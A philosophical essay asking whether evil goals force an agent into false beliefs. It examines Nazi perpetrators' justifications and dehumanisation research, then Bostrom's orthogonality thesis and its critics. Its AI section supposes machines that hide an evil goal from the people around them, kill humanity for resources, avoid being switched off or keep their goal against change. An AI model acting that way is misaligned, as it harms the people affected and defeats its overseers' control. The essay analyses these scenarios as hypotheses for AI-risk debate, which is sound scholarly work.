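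A study of 106 prisoners may help to explain the mixture. Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers (2018), in *Psychopaths Fail to Automatically Take the Perspective of Others*, asked prisoners to report either what they could see themselves or what a figure on a screen could see. Most people find the figure's view distracting even when they only have to report their own. Prisoners with high psychopathy scores found it less distracting, but they could take the figure's view when the task required it. If this carries over to ordinary life, such a man can work out what you are thinking when he wants something from you, but doesn't do so the rest of the time. His picture of other people would then be incomplete, though each part of it could be accurate.

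None of these studies can distinguish applying a moral word from predicting how others apply it. A prisoner who sorts the acts correctly may be judging them himself or recalling what respectable people say about them, and he gets the same score either way. To tell the difference, researchers would need cases that most people judge wrongly, and would have to know the right answers themselves.

Psychopaths are also poor substitutes for Karl. People score higher on the checklist if they are impulsive and irresponsible, but Karl plans carefully, keeps his appointments and may adore his children. He might understand cruelty even if psychopaths do not. And proof that psychopaths understand it perfectly would not settle whether Karl's indifference is a fault in his reason.

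## How perpetrators justify and describe what they do

Putnam thought anyone who pursues Nazi goals will either argue badly for them or come to describe people badly. Historians and psychologists can check whether this usually happens, if that is what he meant. Nazi Germany is the natural place to start, because the people who planned and carried out the murder of the Jews left speeches, letters and diaries in which they explained themselves.

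### The claims behind the killing

The Nazis' main claim was that the world's Jews acted together as one hostile power. In a March 1942 speech, Hitler said that Jewish "wire pullers" had united democracy and Bolshevism in a conspiracy to annihilate Europe. In fact, Jews made up less than 1 per cent of the German population when Hitler came to power, and they disagreed about politics and religion as other people did.

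Believers in the conspiracy often cited the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, supposedly the record of a secret Jewish meeting. *The Times* of London exposed the text as a forgery in 1921. Hitler wrote in *Mein Kampf* that a German newspaper's repeated claims that it was forged were the best proof that it was genuine. Joseph Goebbels, later Hitler's propaganda minister, wrote in his diary in 1924 that he thought the text was a forgery but believed in its inner truth.

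The Nazi theory of race was also flawed. Officials had no physical test for "Jewish blood", so the 1935 regulations required them to count any grandparent who had belonged to a Jewish congregation as Jewish. A Lutheran woman who had converted to Judaism to marry a Jew therefore counted as racially Jewish when officials classified her grandchildren.

The perpetrators' justifications fit Putnam's prediction of "crazy and false arguments". But many people believed in a Jewish conspiracy before anyone planned a genocide, so the arguments alone don't show that the goal of genocide produced them.

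### Himmler at Posen

On 4 October 1943, Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, spoke to his senior officers in Posen, now Poznań. In the extract Yad Vashem published as *From a Speech by Himmler before Senior SS Officers in Poznan*, he promised to talk openly for once about the "evacuation" of the Jews, and immediately called it their extermination. He said that most of his listeners knew what it was like to see a thousand corpses lying side by side, so he probably had less need to make excuses to them than to almost any other audience.

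Himmler made excuses for the murder of the Jews. He said that if they had still been living in Germany's bombed cities, they would have been saboteurs and agitators, and Germany would have sunk back to the conditions of 1916 and 1917. He claimed a "moral right" to destroy a people that, he said, had wanted to destroy the Germans. He was proud that his men had "stayed decent", and he threatened to execute any who stole even one mark from the victims.

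In another part of the speech, included in The History Place's *Audio Excerpts from the speech given by Heinrich Himmler*, Himmler told the SS to be honest, decent, loyal and friendly to people of their own blood "and to no one else". He used moral words constantly and knew what honesty and loyalty are, unlike the Nazi Putnam imagined, for whom words like "just" are obsolete. But he limited whom his men owed honesty and loyalty to, and he had only false reasons for doing so.

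He also complained about party members who supported the extermination but each had one "decent Jew" to save, which he considered a weakness. His complaint suggests that many Germans could describe a Jewish neighbour accurately while believing lies about Jews in general, so a false theory about a group need not distort all of a person's judgments.

Two days later, Himmler explained to party leaders why he was having children killed. *Himmler Speech* quotes him as saying that he didn't feel entitled to kill the men and let their children grow up to take revenge on German sons and grandsons. Oskar Gröning, who served in the SS at Auschwitz, made a similar argument in racial terms. *Himmler's Posen speech* quotes him as saying that the children were not the enemy "at the moment" and that the enemy was "the blood in them".

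Himmler argued for killing the children because he expected them to feel what anyone would feel about the murder of their father. That argument doesn't depend on their race. He may have been right about how they would feel, but he left out that they would have this grievance only because he had their fathers killed.

*Distortions of Normativity* (Pauer-Studer and Velleman, 2010) quotes Nazi officials who justified killing by pointing to hunger and overcrowding, but left out that the Germans had created these real dangers and could have ended them. In July 1941, Rolf-Heinz Höppner wrote to Adolf Eichmann that there might not be enough food that winter for the Jews in his region, and suggested that it might be most humane to use "a quick-acting agent" to kill those who couldn't work. SS doctors at Auschwitz argued that the camp should admit fewer prisoners because overcrowding could cause epidemics.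 Admitting fewer meant sending more prisoners straight to the gas chambers.

Putnam's idea that a description can be true and still inadequate fits these cases well. Höppner's statements about the food supply may all be true, but his argument works only because he treats German policy as something no one could control.

### Mild words

Nazi officials called deportation to a death camp "evacuation", a gassing a "special action" and the murder of disabled patients "euthanasia". These terms helped them keep the killing secret and deceive their victims, so they don't prove that the officials deceived themselves. Johann Paul Kremer, a doctor who served at Auschwitz for three months in 1942, used "special action" in his private diary. But after the first gassing he attended, he also wrote that Auschwitz was rightly called an extermination camp and that Dante's *Inferno* seemed almost a comedy by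 comparison.

A word can slowly change how its users think. A prisoner who had worked with the Auschwitz doctors recalled that they called gassing "Therapia Magna", or great therapy. At first they used the term ironically, but it later became their ordinary name for the gas chambers, and they spoke as if gassing people did them a favour by saving them from typhus.

The psychologist Albert Bandura gave the name "moral disengagement" to the ways people free themselves from their own moral standards. *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues, 1996) lists several of them. People connect a harmful act with a worthy purpose, give it a harmless name, spread the responsibility, play down the injury, or vilify the victim. The paper cites an experiment by Ed Diener and others in which adults behaved much more aggressively towards someone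 when the experimenters gave the assault an innocent label than when they called it aggression.

### Three men who took part

The philosophers Pauer-Studer and Velleman wanted to know why ordinary morality did not stop people from taking part. They studied the diaries or letters of three men and found three quite different ways of thinking.

Karl Kretschmer, a pharmacist, served with a killing unit in Russia in 1942. He wrote to his wife that the war was "a Jewish war", so the Jews were the first to feel it, and that his comrades were fighting for their people's existence. He assured his family that he was "not shooting immoderately". The sight of dead women and children upset him, but he decided this was a weakness he could overcome by looking at corpses more often.

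Kretschmer fits Putnam's account closely. He believed a lie about the war, and it led him to misjudge his own revulsion, which he might otherwise have taken as a warning. Pauer-Studer and Velleman note that he aimed for a kind of Aristotelian mean between what he saw as cowardice and sadism. He told his wife he had concluded that the killing was the only way to keep the German people safe, and that he therefore did not want to think or write about it any more. He may have doubted this conclusion, since people don't usually have to stop thinking about conclusions they are confident in.

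Kremer, the doctor, is a worse fit. He had joined the party early, but he held a theory of inheritance that contradicted its racial doctrine. He wrote in the margin of his diary that there is no Aryan or Jewish science, "only true or false science". He never expressed hatred of the prisoners. At Auschwitz he attended 14 gassings, in which the SS killed more than 10,000 people. He also picked out starving patients whose organs he wanted to study, asked them how much weight they had lost, and took samples after an orderly had killed them by injection. Pauer-Studer and Velleman think he saw all this as medical work, and could believe he was upholding his profession's standards because he never killed anyone himself.

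Felix Landau, an Austrian who had belonged to Nazi organisations since he was 15, kept a diary while he was shooting Jews and Poles near Lvov in July 1941. He wondered what a group of prisoners were thinking as they dug their own graves, and guessed that each had a small hope of not being shot. The scene reminded him of the day in 1934 when he had faced a machine gun. He found it strange that he felt no pity. Mostly he complained that he had wanted honest combat and had got a tiring job instead, though he was pleased that everyone admired his work.

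Pauer-Studer and Velleman argue that these men's principles remained largely intact. To apply a principle such as respect for persons, people need some sense of which facts raise a moral question, and they learn this from others. Barbara Herman calls what they learn "rules of moral salience". Nazi society taught Kretschmer to see sparing people as a temptation to be resisted, and Kremer's colleagues taught him to see selection for the gas chamber as a kind of triage.

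Herman herself doubts that this was much of an obstacle. She wrote that individual Nazis were quite able to see who was a person and what nobody may do to a person. She later told Pauer-Studer and Velleman that German culture was rich enough for these men to question what they heard, and that they were therefore responsible for their false beliefs. Kremer's case supports her view, because he fiercely questioned official doctrine when it threatened his career.

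The letters and diaries also show that taking part in a massacre didn't require much distortion. Landau's guess about the prisoners' hopes was perceptive, and Kremer called what he saw "the most horrible of all horrors". But none of the three seems to have had the destruction of the Jews as a final goal of his own, as Hitler did, though Kretschmer came closest. Kremer wanted specimens and a professorship, and Landau wanted praise and a letter from his mistress. They are more like the mine owner than like Karl, and someone who only goes along with another person's goal may need fewer beliefs to support it.

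### Eichmann in Jerusalem and before

The best-known dispute about a perpetrator's mind concerns Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. Hannah Arendt attended his trial and concluded in *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963) that he could not think from another person's standpoint. As Pauer-Studer and Velleman recount, he told a Jewish police officer at length why the SS had never promoted him beyond lieutenant colonel, and seemed to expect sympathy. He said he wanted to make peace with his "former enemies", as if there had been a war between two sides. He could also quote Kant's categorical imperative fairly accurately, and was proud that he had made no exceptions for Jews with influential friends.

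If Arendt was right, Eichmann is strong evidence for Putnam's view. On her account, he wasn't stupid, but his stock phrases kept him from seeing what he had done or whom he was talking to.

*Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011), by the German philosopher Bettina Stangneth, concludes that the dull official Hannah Arendt saw in court was a role Eichmann was playing to save his life. Stangneth studied what he wrote and said in Argentina before Israeli agents captured him, including long recorded conversations with Willem Sassen, a Dutch journalist and former SS man. In those conversations, Eichmann called himself a cautious bureaucrat but also a fanatical fighter for his own blood. He said he would have been satisfied only if the Nazis had killed all 10.3 million Jews on their list, because they would then have destroyed an enemy.

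Eichmann may have exaggerated in Argentina too, since he was talking to admirers. But Sassen's circle hoped to hear that the death toll was a Jewish invention, and he disappointed them by confirming the murders.

In Stangneth's account, Eichmann read other people well, knew what judges would make of an obedient clerk, and chose his words to suit each audience. Yet he falsely saw the Jews as a warring enemy, and he kept this belief after the war, when he no longer needed it to do his job. Arendt and Stangneth both describe a serious distortion in his thinking, but Arendt attributed it to a general failure to think about other people, whereas Stangneth describes a clever man who never questioned one false belief.

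### Does the description lead to the harm?

We can't tell from a person's letters and speeches whether describing people badly led him to harm them, or the reverse. Bandura, Underwood and Fromson (1975) tested the first possibility in *Disinhibition of Aggression through Diffusion of Responsibility and Dehumanization of Victims*. They asked students to supervise a group in another room and punish its poor decisions with electric shocks, on a scale from 1 to 10. Nobody actually received a shock. Before starting, some students overheard that the group's members were perceptive and understanding, some overheard that they were an animalistic, rotten bunch, and the rest heard nothing good or bad about them. The experimenters also told some students that they alone would set the shock level, and others that it would be the average of several supervisors' choices.

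Students gave the strongest shocks to people they had heard described as animalistic and "rotten", and the weakest to people they had heard praised. They also gave stronger shocks when they shared responsibility, but the description had a larger effect. When punishment failed to improve the decisions of the groups described as rotten, the students increased the shocks especially sharply.

The students did not want to hurt anyone when they arrived, so a few words were enough to produce cruelty without a cruel goal. But "animalistic" and "rotten" are insults as well as denials of humanity, and the students may have just disliked the people described that way. *Animalistic slurs increase harm by changing perceptions of social desirability* (2023) tests this possibility with an invented political group. People who read animal slurs about the group's members became more willing to see them harmed.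 They found the members less appealing, but did not think they had fewer uniquely human qualities. *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions* (2024) reports a similar result for punishment.

Putnam could accept these findings, because calling people rotten without evidence describes them poorly, whether or not the speaker thinks they are human.

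### Or does the harm lead to the description?

Castano and Giner-Sorolla (2006), in *Not quite human*, tested the opposite direction. They ran three experiments in which people learned about a mass killing by a group to which they belonged. The pairs of groups were humans and aliens, the British and Australian Aborigines, and white Americans and Native Americans. The researchers then measured how far participants credited the victims with emotions that people tend to regard as uniquely human. (Regret and nostalgia are typical examples, whereas animals can feel fear.)

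Participants ascribed fewer of these emotions to the victims when they had learned that their own group was responsible for the deaths. Knowing only that the victims had died in large numbers did not have this effect. None of the participants had killed anyone, and nobody was asking them to, so they can't have been preparing themselves for violence. Castano and Giner-Sorolla suggest that people view victims this way to recover their peace of mind when something threatens their self-image.

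The participants also felt more collective guilt, and how much they felt was unrelated to how far they denied the victims' emotions. *What do I Care* found similarly mixed effects in experiments with 124 people in Chile, on relations with indigenous people, and 158 in Bosnia, on the 1992–1995 war. Reminding people of their group's responsibility increased their empathy by making them accept that responsibility, but also reduced it by making them ascribe fewer complex emotions to the victims.

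These are small changes in how people fill in a questionnaire, and denying that someone feels nostalgia is much less extreme than calling him a bacillus. But Himmler's statements suggest that something similar happened on a larger scale. In May 1940, when the Nazis still planned to deport the Jews, he wrote that he rejected the physical extermination of a people as "un-German and impossible". By October 1943 he was calling it a moral right and a page of glory. He had known the stories about Jewish conspiracies all along, and German policy changed far more between those dates than the evidence did.

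### Victims whom the persecutor sees as human

In *Humanism: A Critique* (2016), the philosopher Kate Manne argued against the familiar theory that people can commit atrocities only after they have stopped seeing their victims as human beings. She argued that seeing someone as human also makes it possible to see her as a rival, a traitor or an upstart, and that people often treat each other brutally for these reasons. In March 1938, crowds in Vienna humiliated Jewish doctors and shopkeepers by forcing them to scrub the pavements, and people try to humiliate only those they see as human.

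*Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* (Rai, Valdesolo and Graham, 2017) distinguishes people who harm others as a means to something else, as a robber does, from people who want their victims to suffer because they think the victims deserve it. In five experiments, dehumanising descriptions made people more willing to imagine harming a stranger for money, but not to punish him for behaving immorally. People who imagined hurting a stranger for money also began, without prompting, to think of him as having less of a mind, so here again the dehumanising view came after the decision to harm. Those who imagined punishing him did not.

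The result makes sense because a person who wants revenge needs a victim who can understand what is happening to him and why. A man who wanted to punish the villagers would therefore remember that they have feelings, while the mine owner who burned the village for its ore would tend to forget it. The man who wanted to punish them would also be more likely to exaggerate what they had done.

Other evidence partly supports this division. In *Why we dehumanize illegal immigrants*, Americans rated immigrants on a scale of pictures running from ape to modern human and explained their answers. Those who thought immigrants deserved to suffer rated them as more human than did those who simply called them less than human or disliked them. But *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice* reports that people who felt more outrage at criminals also dehumanised them more, whatever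 the crime.

Some of this conflict comes from different definitions. In *Reply to Fincher et al*, Rai and colleagues defended measuring only whether people deny that a victim has thoughts and feelings, while other researchers use broader measures. Someone who calls a murderer a savage may have a very low opinion of his character yet have no doubt that he can think and feel.

In *Dehumanization and mass violence*, Landry, Orr and Mere (2022) looked for both patterns in Nazi propaganda. They collected passages about Jews from 140 texts published between 1927 and 1945, about 57,000 words in all, and counted words for mental states. Some of these words, such as "hurt" and "enjoy", concerned experience, and others, such as "plan" and "think", concerned agency, the ability to reason and act on purpose.

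In propaganda passages about Jews, words for experience became rarer in the years before July 1941, when the researchers date the beginning of the Holocaust. These words became more common in passages about other subjects, so the decline wasn't part of a general change in style. After July 1941, words for agency became more common in the passages about Jews, especially words about plans and malice. The researchers suggest that propagandists were now presenting Jews as demons, both clever and wicked.

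The numbers don't support this second finding very well, because words for agency jumped by almost the same amount in the passages that weren't about Jews. People write more about plans during a war, which could explain both increases. The main difference came afterwards, when agency words continued to rise slightly in the antisemitic passages and fell in the others. The researchers, who call their results suggestive, also had enough text for only 58 of the 210 months, with most of the gaps before July 1941, and one person chose all the passages.

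The timing doesn't settle which came first, either. The decline began before the mass killing, when the persecution was already under way. By 1941 the regime had driven Jews out of public jobs, taken away their citizenship and seized their businesses, and its propagandists may have been excusing those acts.

Within a few sentences of his speech, Himmler called the Jews agitators and saboteurs, and then a bacillus, which can't agitate or want to destroy anyone. The philosopher David Livingstone Smith has argued that persecutors often see their victims as human and subhuman at the same time. If so, Putnam was right that persecutors have a distorted picture of people, but the distortion comes from contradiction rather than from a lack of human concepts.

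### The Athenians at Melos

In 416 BC, during its war with Sparta, Athens sent an army to Melos, a small island that wanted to stay neutral. In his *History of the Peloponnesian War*, Thucydides presents a conversation between the Athenian envoys and the Melian leaders. The envoys say they won't pretend that Athens deserves its empire for beating the Persians, or that Melos has harmed them, because nobody would believe it. They say both sides know that people discuss justice only when they are equally strong, and that otherwise the strong do what they can and the weak put up with it.

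The Athenians want Melos to submit because their other subjects would take its independence as a sign that Athens is weak. The Melians answer that the gods and the Spartans will help them. The Athenians tell them not to rely on either, and the Spartans send no help. After a siege, the Melians surrender. The Athenians kill all the men they capture and sell the women and children as slaves.

The Athenian envoys want something evil, or at least accept it, but they describe the situation clearly. They don't slander the Melians or call them animals, and they predict what will happen better than the Melians do. They therefore seem to escape both of Putnam's charges.

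One reason to be careful with this example is that Thucydides was in exile at the time and probably composed much of the conversation himself. The envoys also talk only about submission, and claim that both sides would benefit if Melos survived. Thucydides gives no speech defending the massacre, so we don't know how the Athenians justified it. The envoys also offer a sort of excuse when they say that gods and men alike rule wherever they can, by a necessity of nature. But the Athenians were not forced to attack Melos, and other cities had sometimes left weaker neighbours alone.

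The audience may explain some of the Athenian envoys' candour. The Melian leaders had kept them away from the ordinary citizens, and threats were more useful with the leaders than talk of justice. Eleven years earlier, the Athenian assembly had debated whether to kill all the men of the rebel city of Mytilene. The politician Cleon, who needed his fellow citizens' votes, told them that the rebels deserved it.

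### Where the excuses come from

Nearly all the leaders of Nazi Germany made false claims and bad arguments, even when no outsider was listening. Among lower-ranking perpetrators, killing was less closely tied to such reasoning. Landau, for example, shot people for weeks with hardly any theory about them. We can't say how often this happens, because the evidence comes mostly from people who wrote letters, kept diaries or defended themselves in court, and someone who feels no need to explain his killing is less likely to leave an explanation.

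How people describe their victims seems to be both a cause and an effect of harming them. Bandura's students became harsher because of a description, and the participants in *Not quite human* changed their description because of a deed. The two effects can reinforce each other. A man who has confiscated his neighbour's shop may look for reasons to think badly of him, and then find it easier to put him on a deportation train. But a description that follows the deed can't have led the person to act, though it may allow him to continue.

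Whether the evil goal itself produces the falsehoods is less clear, because people with no evil goal use the same excuses. Bandura and colleagues studied these excuses in schoolchildren, and the British participants who thought less of Aboriginal victims presumably wished them no harm. Like Himmler, these people wanted to think well of themselves or their group.

But the wish to feel justified doesn't always lead people to say false things. A surgeon who has to amputate a child's leg also wants to feel justified, and she can tell the truth about the infection. No truth would have justified Kretschmer, so he lied. People therefore distort the facts when they want a justification and the facts don't justify their aims. A goal can be one that the facts don't justify, but whether someone wants a justification for it depends on the person.

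The need for cooperation also pushes perpetrators to justify what they do. A ruler who wants to murder millions of people needs thousands of willing helpers, and most of them will want to hear that they are in the right. He needn't believe this himself, but he may well come to after repeating it for years to people who admire him for it. In a book on Nazi legal theory, partly republished as *Sources of the Nazi Racial Ideology*, Pauer-Studer (2025) examined the regime's lawyers, who wanted to unite law with morality so that citizens would obey from ethical conviction and not only from fear.

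Someone who had no wish to feel justified and needed nobody's willing help could want what Himmler wanted and have no reason to lie about it, to himself or anyone else. There are few clear examples of such a person in history, since nearly all real perpetrators had a conscience to quiet or followers to persuade.

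## What follows for intelligence and final goals

Unlike most perpetrators, a machine might have no wish to feel justified and no need of willing helpers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that we also can't count on intelligence to give a machine decent goals. According to his orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go together with more or less any final goal. (Orthogonal axes on a graph are at right angles, so a point can have any position on one whatever its position on the other.)

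Bostrom imagined machines whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate pi for ever, or make as many paperclips as possible. The paperclip maximiser has become the standard example. A powerful one might kill everyone to use the atoms in their bodies. Like the mine owner who burned the village, it would act without malice, but the thesis covers malicious goals too.

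He allowed for some exceptions. A very simple system couldn't have a very complicated goal, because it wouldn't have enough memory, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would soon make itself less intelligent.

Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He avoided the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it for more than this. Parfit, for example, thought it irrational not to care about pain on future Tuesdays. Bostrom took no side, since a man with this attitude could still be an excellent planner.

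He also thought the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs can move people to act without a desire. A machine might have a desire strong enough to outweigh such a belief, or it might become extremely good at planning without acquiring the belief. It might even work so differently from us that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire. And if there are moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them, a machine could lack the ability to understand them that well.

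Someone can therefore accept the thesis and still call every evil goal irrational. Bostrom wanted to know what machines might do, and a machine that is irrational by a philosopher's standard may still be very powerful.

### Possible, easy or likely

A highly intelligent machine with an evil goal might be possible, might be as easy to build as one with a good goal, and might be likely to exist one day. These claims need different evidence. For example, an engineer could build a lorry that only drives backwards, and it might cost no more than an ordinary lorry, but nobody expects to see one on the road.

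Bostrom's thesis is only that such machines are possible. He said in a note that the thesis doesn't imply it would be easy to give a superintelligent machine whatever goal we like. Elsewhere in the paper, he wrote that a machine that counts sand would be easier to build than one with human values. That may be true, but the thesis doesn't support it.

A machine could have a dangerous goal, but that doesn't make it likely to have one. Very few possible goals are compatible with human survival, so a machine with a randomly chosen goal would almost certainly be dangerous. But designers don't choose goals at random, and most of them want humanity to survive. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) interprets the thesis more carefully, as the claim that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal.

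In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong pointed out that the original thesis is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. He excluded these goals, along with goals too complicated for any agent to use, and defended the narrower thesis that highly intelligent agents could have more or less any of the remaining goals.

If a machine's goal is a separate part of its program, its designers can replace it with another. Many systems have no such part, so Armstrong looked for other methods. People have had an enormous variety of goals, and if we can build a machine with human-level intelligence, we can probably give it one of them. He also imagined an "anti-agent", whose only goal is to frustrate one particular person. Vengeful people are a little like this, and some keep seeking revenge after their enemy is dead.

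Armstrong's best argument concerns an Oracle, a superintelligent system that only answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. If we could build one, we could connect it to a less intelligent machine with any goal we liked. This machine would ask the Oracle about every available action and choose the one that best served its goal, so the two together would be a superintelligent agent with that goal. Someone who denies the thesis must therefore say that nobody could build an Oracle, even though every superintelligence has to be able to predict the results of its own actions. The denier's best reply is that a system can't learn to predict so much without also acquiring goals that affect its answers, but this claim needs evidence.

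Armstrong also asked why clever machines would all end up with the same goals. He quoted an online commentator who wondered how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. A designer with an immoral goal would try to stop his machine from becoming moral, and a self-improving machine would try to keep its goal.

Arbital's online reference article *Orthogonality Thesis* adds a stronger version, which says that building an intelligent agent with a certain goal involves no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve the goal. Suppose aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them, and a machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason in the same way. It wouldn't need a blind spot to stop it from noticing that paperclips are pointless.

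One objection is that this style of argument proves too much. Some possible mind believes that 2 + 2 = 5, but we would not expect it to be as capable as a mind that can add. The article's answer is that a mind with bad arithmetic will make bad predictions, while a mind that prefers paperclips need not. This is a good answer for paperclips, but when the goal concerns people, it assumes that bad values never lead to bad predictions, which someone who agrees with Putnam might dispute.

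The researcher Paul Christiano doubted the strong version for other reasons. In comments on the Arbital article, he said 99 per cent was far too much confidence in the claim that machines with every goal could be equally efficient, or even half as efficient as the best. For instance, he thought caring about their own sensory inputs might be the only goal people can reliably train into powerful systems. He also thought human values were more likely than paperclips to be among the unworkable goals, so it may be bad news if the thesis is false.

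### A planner with its goal reversed

Suppose snow has cut off a village, and a computer program controls the only food convoy. The program has a world model, which forecasts the results of each order it could give, and a scoring rule, which gives a higher score when fewer people die. It issues the order with the highest expected score.

| Order | Forecast | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Take the valley road | The convoy arrives late and 60 people die | 60 |
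| Take the mountain road | 70% chance that it arrives early and 10 die, 30% chance that it gets stuck and 200 die | 67 |
| Stay in the depot | No food arrives and 200 die | 200 |

The program chooses the valley road. If someone puts a minus sign in front of the score and changes nothing else, the program's forecasts stay the same, but it seems bound to keep the convoy in the depot.

But a good world model will also forecast how the drivers will respond. If the program tells them to stay, they will call the order callous and take the valley road anyway, and 60 people will die. If it tells them to take the mountain road, they will consider the order brave and obey it. The reversed program therefore chooses the mountain road, with 67 expected deaths.

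A Humean predicts that the reversed program will get nothing wrong. Its forecasts are exactly as accurate as before, and it has chosen the best available means to its end. (As with the agent whose preferences reverse a kind person's, the minus sign breaks no rule of consistency.)

The reversed program has a harder job because it has to hide its goal from people who would gladly have helped the original. It may also need forecasts about unusual plans, which could be unreliable if the world model was trained mainly on records of people trying to save lives. Neither handicap is a fault in its reasoning, because a program that tried to save prisoners in a country run by Karl would have the same two problems.

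### Predicting what people will call cruel

Putnam's charge of arguing badly doesn't apply to the reversed program, because the program never argues for its goal. If the drivers ask for a reason, it may have to give a false one, but it needn't treat that reason as true when it makes forecasts. It is like the minister who invents a conspiracy without believing in it.

It might still describe people badly. To foresee what the drivers will do, it must predict which orders they will call callous. If it works from a list of examples, as the office visitor did, the drivers will sometimes surprise it, and its plans will fail.

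However, the original program would make the same mistakes as the one with the reversed score, because both have the same world model. Putnam's view implies that an evil machine is less capable only if the machine's goal affects what it learns about people. His argument therefore bears much more on whether evil machines are as easy to build as good ones than on whether they are possible.

An evil goal may not make a machine learn less. The mine owner knows little about the villagers because he isn't curious about them, but a machine doesn't need curiosity to investigate something. Arbital gives the example of a paperclip maximiser, which would study science because the results help it make paperclips. A machine that wanted the ore would study the villagers for as long as they could get in its way, and one that wanted them to suffer would have even more reason to do so.

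A machine that uses words like "cruel" only to predict what people will say and do could make wrong predictions where those people are mistaken. In Putnam's obtuse community, many people don't see that the father's teasing is cruel, and a machine that copied their judgments would miss it too. Those judgments would be a poor guide to how the boy will behave as an adult. But the machine could learn from the boy himself, who cries, stops sleeping and avoids his father. It could then predict his behavior accurately without needing to decide whether his father was cruel.

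Putnam could still call this machine's view of the boy inadequate, because its own account might leave out what his aunt most wants to know. But if the machine can predict what a perceptive person would tell her, it can tell her the same thing. We may still want to say that it doesn't see what is wrong with the teasing, but it doesn't need to see this to pursue its goals.

### Gewirth's argument for machines

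If Gewirth's principle binds every agent, it also binds machines. Armstrong reports that András Kornai's work on the morality of AI starts from Gewirth's argument.

The objection that needing something isn't the same as claiming a right to it is even stronger for the reversed program. The program needs electricity, a working radio and no one to switch it off, but nothing in its forecasts or scores amounts to the thought that people ought to leave it alone. If Karl denied having this thought, we might not believe him, because people usually resent interference, but we have no such reason to attribute the thought to the program.

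Korsgaard's argument applies only to someone who can stop and ask whether an impulse gives them a reason to act. The program does not do this. A follower of Korsgaard could say that the program isn't an agent in Korsgaard's sense, and that its choices are more like an animal's behaviour. That may be correct, but then we can't use her theory to predict what the program will do.

A more reflective machine might be an agent in her sense, and its evil will would then contradict itself, but such a machine could still exist. Kantians believe that some evil people are clever, so they already accept that a will can contradict itself and still get a lot done. Unlike the warlord with his coins, a machine that claims rights for itself and denies them to others loses nothing by being inconsistent, and its forecast of 67 deaths is no less accurate.

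To reject Bostrom's thesis, a Kantian would have to add that greater intelligence tends to remove the contradiction. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon come close to saying this without relying on Kant's theory.

### Would a clever machine reconsider its goal?

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), Müller and Cannon examined the argument that AI could destroy humanity. As they reconstruct it, one premise is that superintelligent machines are a realistic prospect and would be out of our control, and the other is Bostrom's thesis. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

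Bostrom defines superintelligence as intelligence that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually every domain of interest. Müller and Cannon call this general intelligence, and say it must include thinking about which goals are worth having, because people can do that. The intelligence that can go with any goal is only instrumental. So the argument draws a conclusion about generally intelligent machines from a premise about instrumentally intelligent ones.

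Müller and Cannon develop the point with an imaginary program that is far better at the board game Go than any existing one. People who worry about such a machine suppose it could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it could not also work out that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. An adult playing chess with a child may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. A machine that can reason about robbing a bank to win at Go ought also to be able to question whether it should be trying to win.

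In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström agreed that a superintelligent machine could think about its goal, but argued that it would need some standard for comparing that goal with others. A paperclip maximiser that considers protecting ecosystems instead would judge both goals by the standard it has, the number of paperclips each would lead to, so it would nearly always keep the old one. It would change its goal in special cases, for example if a stronger machine promised it a huge number of paperclips for doing so.

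Häggström thinks Müller and Cannon confuse being able to consider a claim with being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligent machine can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it will be too intelligent to believe that it is. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", it is false that keeping promises is always better, and the machine will see this sooner than we would.

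Häggström's argument works only if "better" means better by the machine's own final goal. Müller and Cannon presumably mean better in a sense that doesn't depend on anyone's goal. Häggström acknowledged this problem and admitted that his argument is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a superintelligent machine can have a fixed final goal.

The other difficulty is that people do change their final goals. A man may spend ten years trying to get rich and then decide it wasn't worth it. Häggström suggests that we do this because we don't clearly know what we want. Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) suggests that the proper comparison is with basic drives such as the need for oxygen, which nobody gives up after reflection. Dung adds that the process that sets a machine's goals may be separate from its reasoning, even if ours isn't.

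These answers are convincing for a machine with a single explicit goal, like the convoy program. They are less convincing for a machine with several vague or conflicting goals, which may need to work out which goals to pursue, much as people do. It could start with both cruel and kind tendencies and settle on either. Müller and Cannon have shown that we can't assume such a machine would keep the goal its designers had in mind, but they haven't shown that it would settle on a good one.

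They think a machine with only instrumental intelligence could do very great damage if people designed or used it badly, so they don't conclude that AI is safe.

### Learning what is good

On the value-based view, the reversed program is mistaken if it believes that the villagers' deaths are good. But it may have no such belief. The scoring rule assigns a number to each result, and the program searches for the highest one. Arbital describes a paperclip maximiser as answering only factual questions, such as how many paperclips each action will produce. If that is right, the machine never considers the value of human life, so it doesn't disagree with us about it. The guise of the good is a claim about people who want things, and extending it to a scoring rule would take a further argument.

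A more intelligent machine might discover that the deaths are bad. *Against Coercion* (2026) suggests that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, people and AI have a decent chance of coming to share the same values. Some critics of Bostrom's thesis argue that a machine clever enough to take over the world would have to know a lot of mathematics, and that the general ability it used to learn mathematics should also lead it to moral truths.

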